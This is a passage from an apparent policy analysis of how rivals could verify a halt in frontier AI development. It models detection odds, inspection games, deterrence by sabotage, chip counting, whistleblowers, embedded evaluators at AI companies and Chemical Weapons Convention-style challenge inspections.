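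The result depends heavily on setting S at 9. If a secret lead of a few months would decide everything, S could be far larger, and perhaps no realistic amount of monitoring would be enough. S would be smaller if the cheated side could catch up. A company that kept chips and research staff ready might cut S to 5, which lowers the threshold to 0.833, so 0.851 is enough. But a covert project also needs idle chips and a full research staff, so keeping them ready makes the company harder to trust.

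| Detection probability in a year | Smallest loss that deters, as a multiple of the gain | Largest cost of being cheated at which a rival stays after a clean year, as a multiple of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (company) | 0.11 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.3 (state) | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 (small-scale research) | 19 | 4.2 |

Getting started is a problem in every row. At a confidence of 0.8, a rival that needs 0.9 shouldn't stop, even opposite a company. It would have to watch for about four months without finding a violation to reach 0.9 for the company, and about two years and three months for the state. Somebody has to hold back during that time without enough evidence to justify it. One way around this is to start with a narrow halt, where being cheated would do less harm. But if half of all secret state programs are impossible to find, confidence in the state levels off at 0.889, below the required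 0.9.

### Why the opaque side deserves a lower starting belief

So far the rival has started at 0.8 for both. That is too high for the state, because a developer that others can hardly see has more reason to cheat, and the rival knows this before it starts watching.

Suppose 100 possible rivals differ only in how tempted they are to cheat. For 60 of them, the gain from cheating is a quarter of the loss from being caught, so they cheat if the detection probability is below 0.2. For 30, the gain equals the loss, so they cheat if it is below 0.5. For the other 10, the gain is twenty times the loss, so they cheat if it is below 0.95. If all 100 are companies with a detection probability of 0.9, only the last 10 cheat. If they are states with a detection probability of 0.3, 40 cheat.

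The starting belief should then be 0.9 for a company and 0.6 for a state. After a clean year, one cheating company is left among the 91 with clean records, so confidence is 0.989. For states, 28 cheats are left among the 88 with clean records, so confidence is 0.682. The gap is now more than 30 percentage points, up from 12 or 13 when both started at 0.8. Poor visibility lowers confidence both by encouraging cheating and by hiding it.

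This assumes that leaders weigh gains and losses in roughly this way. Some governments will keep a promise because they do not want the weapon, as the United States did after 1969. The Soviet Union refused to believe that the United States had kept its promise, which shows that an honest government may get little credit for doing so.

### Inspection games

The calculations above assume that watching is constant and takes no resources. Game theorists have studied, since the early 1960s, inspection games in which the watcher decides whether looking is worth the resources it takes.

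Suppose a thorough inspection of a company costs the watcher 1, finds cheating nine times in ten, and saves the watcher 10 when it does. If the watcher always inspected, the company would never cheat and the inspections would waste money, but if it never inspected, the company would always cheat. In the stable outcome, both therefore act unpredictably. If the company's gain from undetected cheating (G) equals its loss from being caught (L), the watcher inspects 56 per cent of the time and the company cheats 11 per cent of the time. At these rates, the company breaks even on cheating and the watcher breaks even on inspecting.

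Doubling the penalty saves the watcher money but doesn't reduce cheating. The watcher can cut inspections to 37 per cent of the time, but the company still cheats 11 per cent of the time because that rate depends on the watcher's costs. If the watcher could commit in advance, through a treaty that fixed inspections at 60 per cent, the cheating would stop altogether. This is a good argument for scheduled monitoring over monitoring that depends on each year's budget.

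None of this helps with the state. If an inspection detects the state's cheating only three times in ten, inspecting every time leaves p, the chance of detection, at 0.3, and the state still gains by cheating. The watcher needs better inspections, which probably require the state's permission.

### Why a state may refuse to be watched

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) tries to explain why so few honest states simply let inspectors in. In its model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond with war or an arms race. The two can also make a deal that saves both the cost of arming. Those savings fund a reward that the first state loses if the second catches it cheating.

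Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the deal holds if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × reward ≥ λ × prize − cost

Let λ be the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the watcher notices it before it is finished. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of secret work costs 1, success is worth 50 more than being punished, and the reward for staying in the deal is 10. To deter the work, τ has to be at least a third if the chance of success is 10 per cent a year, and at least 0.875 if it is 20 per cent. Faster AI progress could therefore make monitoring that was nearly good enough far too weak.

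Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always meet it, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would do no better than it would without a deal, because its rival would respond just as soon.

But inspectors also learn things they can use in a war. A visit to check a base for banned weapons may show how to attack it. So there is also a security requirement, which limits how much the inspected state can reveal. If a rival needs a detection probability of 0.5 and the inspected state can't safely allow more than 0.4, there is no deal, even though both would be better off with one.

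The trade-off is milder where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press has already reported much of what inspectors would see, and harsher where the military owns the sites and the government hides a lot besides weapons. The company fits the first case fairly well and the state fits the second, so the state's program, which most needs inspecting, also has the most to lose from an inspection.

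The historical evidence comes from Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. On this account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

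These cases support a halt in activities that a rival can already see, such as the construction of very large data centres. They are weaker evidence about motives, because a state with something to hide would also complain about spies. If 70 per cent of honest states and 90 per cent of cheating states would refuse intrusive inspections, a refusal should lower a rival's confidence that a state is honest only from 80 per cent to about 76 per cent.

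Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI. The first is that successful arming becomes public at once, but a developer can use a powerful AI system internally for months without anyone outside knowing. The second is that the watcher never mistakes compliance for cheating. Dropping either assumption makes a deal harder to reach. However, an appendix to the article shows that the result still holds if the model is changed in one important way, to let both states arm.

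New technology doesn't necessarily ease the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that information a state collects to check an agreement can also give it a military advantage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to AI computing. A record of how a data centre uses its chips might confirm that no forbidden run took place, but also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its hardware is, and how quickly the country could redirect computing to an emergency.

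Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt, and domestic opponents of the deal use the doubt to demand more access. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology, and somebody would have to make the same judgement about the 0.9 used here.

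Another, simpler reason to refuse is that a government expecting to win the race and stay ahead afterwards has little to gain from any arrangement that warns its rivals.

### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

More information doesn't always make the two sides safer, either. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

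How much risk the teams take depends on how bitter their rivalry is, how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, and what they know. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, capability matters a lot | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, cutting corners matters more | 50% | 78% | 67% |

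In the first row, enmity is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the maximum capability is 2. In the second, both are 0.5. Ignorance is safest in both rows. Publishing everyone's progress adds danger between bitter rivals, because a leader that sees a competitor close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Between milder rivals who gain a lot by cutting corners, publishing is less dangerous than each team knowing only its own position.

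The highest score always wins in that model, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. At a decisiveness of 5, a lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time, and at 20 it wins 88 per cent. In their main example with strong enmity, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the leader gains less by cutting corners against a close competitor, and a laggard that can see it is far behind tends to give up.

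Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a historical case close to this problem. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts couldn't check, and the Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that credible information might have prevented a dangerous build-up. That is plausible for the early years, but the American force passed 1,000 by 1965, so most of the growth came after the mistake had been corrected. A build-up that begins from fear of an opaque rival may therefore continue even after better information arrives.

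In both models the two sides always have the same kind of information, so neither covers a race between an open team and a closed one. A variant of the simpler model gives a rough idea of such a race. It uses the bitter rivals from the first row, but the closed team sees the open team's capability and safety level before choosing its own safety level. The open team does best by giving up half its capability for safety, and the closed team then gives up just enough safety to overtake it whenever it can. The risk of disaster is 33 per cent, the same as when both keep their capability secret, but the open team wins only a quarter of the races instead of half.

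This asymmetry gives the open side more reason to want a halt, because it would probably lose the race, but also more reason to hide its work if it doubts that the halt will last. A possible compromise is to share less. To trust a halt, a rival has to know whether the other side is still working, not how good its models are. Two close competitors could share whether they are still working without learning that they are close.

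### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rather deter cheating by increasing the cheater's losses than by making detection more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and they think the threat of sabotage already restrains everyone. States would begin with spying, then escalate to hidden tampering with training, open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium because "each side, fearing the other's secret work, would simply continue."

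The threat of sabotage increases the loss, L. At a detection probability of 0.3, a state will keep its promise if the loss is at least 2.3 times the gain, and losing its data centres might be that bad. At 0.05, the loss has to be 19 times the gain, which would probably mean threatening something much worse than the loss of the project.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals can't see each other's AI work well enough for deterrence to succeed. American officials might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new algorithm and respond too late. Chips and buildings reveal little about progress, a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and the work is spread over many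 laboratories. Spying for deterrence also looks like spying to steal. Arnold thinks the United States has the harder job, since Chinese laboratories are probably much more difficult to infiltrate than Western ones.

The danger appears real on the earlier numbers. With a false-alarm rate of one in ten, more than half the attacks that followed an alarm about a state would hit one that had stopped. The danger is greater if missing a cheat is nine times as bad as attacking an honest rival, because a government should then attack whenever it puts the chance of cheating above 10 per cent. After a year without an alarm, that chance is 2.4 per cent for the company and 14.9 per cent for the state. The government would therefore attack the state without any alarm, and would be wrong 85 per cent of the time.

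Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, even without a doctrine of sabotage, because frightened states would attack anyway. An agreed ladder of responses, with talks about where the limits lie, would at least give those states steps to take before going to war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated AI research to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. They also argue that deterrence gives states a reason to accept inspections, which few would otherwise be quick to accept.

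The uncertainty would exist even without MAIM, but the policy makes mistakes harder to undo. A government that loses faith in a halt can restart its own research and stop again if it turns out to be wrong, whereas it can't take back a strike on a data centre.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a problem with the claim that deterrence would bring inspections. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack if its rival crosses some limit, but it can't tell whether the rival has crossed the limit until it has the inspections. MIRI, which favours an international halt, would set the limits earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing, which outsiders can see. It also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. The essay's author had watched players try sabotage in war games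 and had never seen it halt AI development.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts the chance that Chinese threats will delay American AI by at least six months at about 25 per cent. That is the product of three guesses: 70 per cent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone, 60 per cent that it will then attack, and 60 per cent that the United States will back down. The resulting standoff's survival would depend on verification, because a state that doubts its rival is under pressure to break out first. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers the standoff to a race should want AI companies not to adopt the strongest security, so that rivals can observe their work, but few governments would agree to leave their best laboratories vulnerable to theft.

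### Three pairs of rivals

The problem is different for two companies, for a company and a state, and for two states. The table uses the 0.9 threshold. The figures in brackets use the starting beliefs that allow for temptation instead of the common starting belief of 0.8.

| Pair | Confidence after a clean year | Who stays |
|---|---|---|
| Company and company | 0.976 each way (0.989) | Both |
| Company and state | The state's in the company: 0.976 (0.989). The company's in the state: 0.851 (0.682) | The state, if it was honest; the company leaves |
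| State and state | 0.851 each way (0.682) | Neither |

Two companies do well, but a real halt would involve more. If a company has four rivals, each of which has stopped with independent probability 0.976, the chance that all four have stopped is 0.906. With five rivals, it is 0.884. One cheat may be enough to make restraint pointless, so adding a sixth company could break a halt that five would have kept, even though each company is easy to watch.

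In the mixed pair, the company may abandon restraint even when both sides are honest, because it can't see whether the state has stopped. The state's ability to see that the company has stopped doesn't solve this problem. The state also has little reason to accept inspections to earn the company's trust, because it already gets most of what it wants to know from prospectuses, product launches and satellite images, and the company has nothing comparable left to offer in return.

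Two states start out worse, but they can trade access site for site, as the United States and the Soviet Union did through inspections under the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Each also has spies and satellites, so 0.3 may be too low for two states. Each can also threaten the other in ways that a company can't.

The detection probability has to rise only to about 0.56 to raise confidence in a rival from 0.8 to 0.9 after one clean year. That is also above the 0.5 needed to deter a state whose gain equals its loss. In the example of the 100 rivals, going from 0.3 to 0.56 would deter 30 of the 40 states that would otherwise cheat, and confidence after a clean year would rise from 0.682 to 0.953. Most of that increase comes from deterrence, so the number of cheats caught understates the value of better monitoring of an opaque state.

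### Open companies and a secret program

A halt between the United States and China would not really pair a transparent rival with an opaque one. American companies are easy to watch, but Beijing has to judge the whole United States, including anything its government does in secret.

Suppose Beijing is 80 per cent confident that all American work has stopped. If any cheating would be equally likely to happen at a company or in a government program, a year with no cheating detected should raise its confidence to 90.9 per cent, just enough for it to stay. But a government that had decided to cheat would know that outsiders watch the companies closely, so it would put all the work in its own program, which they don't. Beijing's confidence would then reach only 85.1 per cent, the same as if the companies had published nothing.

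Counting the companies' chips would still put an upper bound on how many a separate government program could have, but it would not show whether the government was using the companies' chips.

Washington could also offer to open its secret sites, but it would then face the same trade-off that makes China reluctant to open its own. American officials may feel that their side has already disclosed a great deal, but from Beijing's perspective, much of that disclosure concerns places where nobody would hide anything.

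## Inspections and other access that could fill the gaps

A state that hides a program can choose to let outsiders check it. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking, three based on equipment and three on people, that would provide largely separate evidence.

| Layer | At a company | In a military program | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips that record what each chip runs | The chip maker has to cooperate | A rival may distrust chips that the state's own suppliers made | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
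| Devices that read the data passing between chips | They could expose trade secrets | They could expose military secrets | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and other physical signals | The owner has to admit equipment | The same, inside a secure site | Needs new sensors and a computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff need protection from dismissal | Staff need protection from prosecution | Could start now; effect uncertain |
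| Interviews with staff | The company has to release staff from confidentiality | The state has to release them from secrecy laws | Could start now; effect uncertain |
| Intelligence collection | Needs nobody's consent | Needs nobody's consent, but is harder | In use; effect uncertain |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify an agreement by itself if states built it fully. But until engineers make a lot more progress, a determined state could probably get around the three layers that rely on equipment.

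*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose permission they need. Satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence don't require the suspected state's approval. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers do require it. The other two methods, tracking where chips are and having chips report forbidden use, depend on rules for chip makers.

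Permission to inspect is easier to get at a company than in a military program, because a government can order a company to admit inspectors, but no higher authority can give that order to a government.

### Declared and undeclared chips

Declared chips are easier to monitor than undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. The inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

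Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip, whether at a company or on a military base. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips at a site and 1,000 of them are missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips picked at random from the register, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

A rival could also check a chip's location without a visit. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take five milliseconds there and back, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres away by cable. The rival would learn which region the chip was in but not which building, which a military might find easier to accept. This would work only if nobody could copy the secret key the chip signs with, and Scher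 and Thiergart think chips probably need better security first.

None of this would reveal a chip that was never on the register. Baker and colleagues want a separate check for unregistered chips. It would have to draw on factory records, intelligence, staff reports and visits to suspicious sites. Suppliers' invoices would help inspectors check a company, but a state that makes its own chips would have to let inspectors into its factories.

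### Checking what the chips are doing

One of the more practical ideas Scher and Thiergart review is slowing the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. That link can carry text to users, but it is too slow for many groups to train one large model together, because they would have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights.

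Suppose a model has a trillion weights and an update takes two bytes for each. At one megabyte a second, sending a single update would take 23 days, but the same link could carry text to about 5,000 users at once. Better methods of distributed training would narrow this gap.

Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code, so this method suits a military site better than most methods do. But it would do little to verify a halt in research, because each group would have about sixteen times the computing capacity that was enough to develop many recent algorithmic innovations.

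A more ambitious option is a secure processor attached to each chip, which could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the job its owner had declared. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. Wasil and colleagues consider methods that depend on chip design the least proven. Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors can reliably classify workloads even with good data.

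Access can make up for missing technology, since an inspector who can read the training code and question the engineers has less need for a secure processor. A company might allow this if it trusted the inspector not to pass anything to competitors, but few armed forces would let a foreign inspector read a weapons program's code.

### Staff and spies

Whistleblower programs have worked in other industries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people received $83 million for reporting Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. For AI, Baker and colleagues propose that staff report only narrow matters, and only to the inspectors, so that they could expose a violation without publishing secrets.

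Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors also meet staff regularly in person, in case an employer stops staff from getting in touch. If a company has 5,000 employees, 100 of whom know about a covert project, inspectors who interview 150 employees at random have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If each interviewee who knows has a one-in-five chance of giving the project away, the chance of exposing it is about 45 per cent. In a special access program, even the list of staff is secret, so inspectors could not choose a fair sample.

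People who expose a state program also risk much more. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in a Moscow newspaper that his country was secretly developing new nerve agents. The authorities jailed him and tried him for disclosing state secrets, though they dropped the case in 1994. A treaty could require states to exempt reports to inspectors from their secrecy laws, but staff would report only if they believed the exemption would protect them.

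Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites, but Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find the agencies' evidence hard to check. A government that learned of a violation from a spy might have to choose between proving the violation to other countries and protecting the spy.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

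Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

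METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, so a rival should give Accenture's findings less weight.

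OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones a rival would most want to know about after a halt.

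METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one selected training run. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a restriction on what they can publish. Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

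Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's assessors also cannot access its internal messaging system, and that Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

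Employees may hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this.

These evaluators are studying whether models misbehave and whether safeguards work. Neither company has asked them to confirm a halt, but they could be good at it. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a rival has a 44 per cent chance of catching a three-month covert project at a company. If embedded evaluators had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing the project and could report it, the combined chance would be 72 per cent, enough to deter a company whose gain from cheating equalled its loss from being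 caught. The improvement would probably be much smaller under OpenAI's present terms.

The companies offer this access voluntarily. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, which is harder to abandon than a pledge. But a state legislature can't send auditors into a Pentagon program, and the accord covers only the companies that signed it. Nothing comparable to embedded evaluators exists for a secret government project in the United States or China.

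### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither statement mentions inspections or a halt.

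On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither country had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

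In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. The channel would therefore depend on what companies told their governments, and a military program could stay outside it.

The channel could still be useful during a halt. If American analysts saw an unexplained data centre in China, they could ask about it before accusing anyone. The answer might be a lie, but it would give them a specific claim to check.

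### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because it covers both private plants and military sites. It came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Each state declares its relevant sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. Member states pass laws requiring private plants to admit the inspectors.

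OPCW inspectors normally visit about 240 industrial sites a year. They also monitored the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. That work ended in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. States can therefore accept routine inspections of military sites when they have declared what is there.

The treaty provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the other state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

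The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The two sides may then negotiate over the boundary of the site, but the state must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. A state would find it hard to remove a large data centre before the team gets inside, though it could clear out a small laboratory.

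The state can protect its secrets through managed access. It may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether a banned substance is present. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern in another way.

The treaty also lets inspectors choose some buildings at random when they can't see them all. If a base has 40 buildings, one of which hides a small AI laboratory, and inspectors can enter ten, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing the right one. If the project occupies four buildings, the chance of entering at least one of them is 70 per cent.

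Managed access would suit an AI agreement that required counting chips, because inspectors could do this with every screen switched off. It would be less useful for determining what the chips were computing, since the evidence would include the code and data that the state wants to hide. Inspectors would need something like the restricted chemical test, a device that shows only whether a forbidden job has run. Nobody has yet finished developing the equipment this would require.

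No state had requested a challenge inspection by December 2026, though governments have held practice ones. An accuser may fear that an inspection would find nothing and clear a guilty state, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return. The United States has also weakened the duty to admit inspectors. Its law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate made keeping samples in the country a condition of ratification.

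The risk of relying on declarations became clear in Russia and Syria. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all 40,000 tonnes of its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, an attacker in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent of the kind Mirzayanov had described, which Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Syria's former government had declared 27 sites, but after it fell, the OPCW suspected that there were more than 100.

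A right to inspect could still provide evidence if states used it, because a suspected state would have to agree or refuse. Suppose a rival is 80 per cent confident that a state has stopped AI work and asks to inspect a suspicious base. Suppose also that a treaty makes refusal a violation, so only 10 per cent of honest states would refuse, compared with 60 per cent of cheats. A refusal would then lower the rival's confidence to 40 per cent, while agreement would raise it to 90 per cent before inspectors had seen anything. Without the treaty, as calculated earlier, a refusal would lower the rival's confidence much less.

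### Who would have to agree

A rival can already find some of the evidence in the first column below when the developer is a company, but almost every substitute for that evidence in a state program needs the consent of the government that would be inspected.

| Trace that a state program lacks | Access that could replace it | Who would have to consent |
|---|---|---|
| Published accounts | Confidential review of the program's spending and purchases | The government, including its defence and intelligence agencies |
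| Suppliers' sales records | Inspectors in chip factories and a shared chip register | The chip makers and the governments of the countries where they operate |
| Permits and planning files | Declaration of every large data centre, with challenge inspections of other sites | The government and its armed forces |
| Public figures on electricity supply | Meters at declared sites | The government and whoever runs the site |
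| Evidence of how the computing is used | Limits on links between chips, or approved monitoring devices | The government and, for features inside chips, the chip makers |
| Product releases | Tests of the program's best models by agreed evaluators | The agency that runs the program |
| Job adverts and public career histories | Interviews from a full staff list | The government, which would have to disclose the list |
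| Employees who can speak to outsiders | Protected reports to inspectors | The government, and probably its legislature, to change secrecy laws |
| Any declaration that the program exists | Intelligence collection | Nobody |
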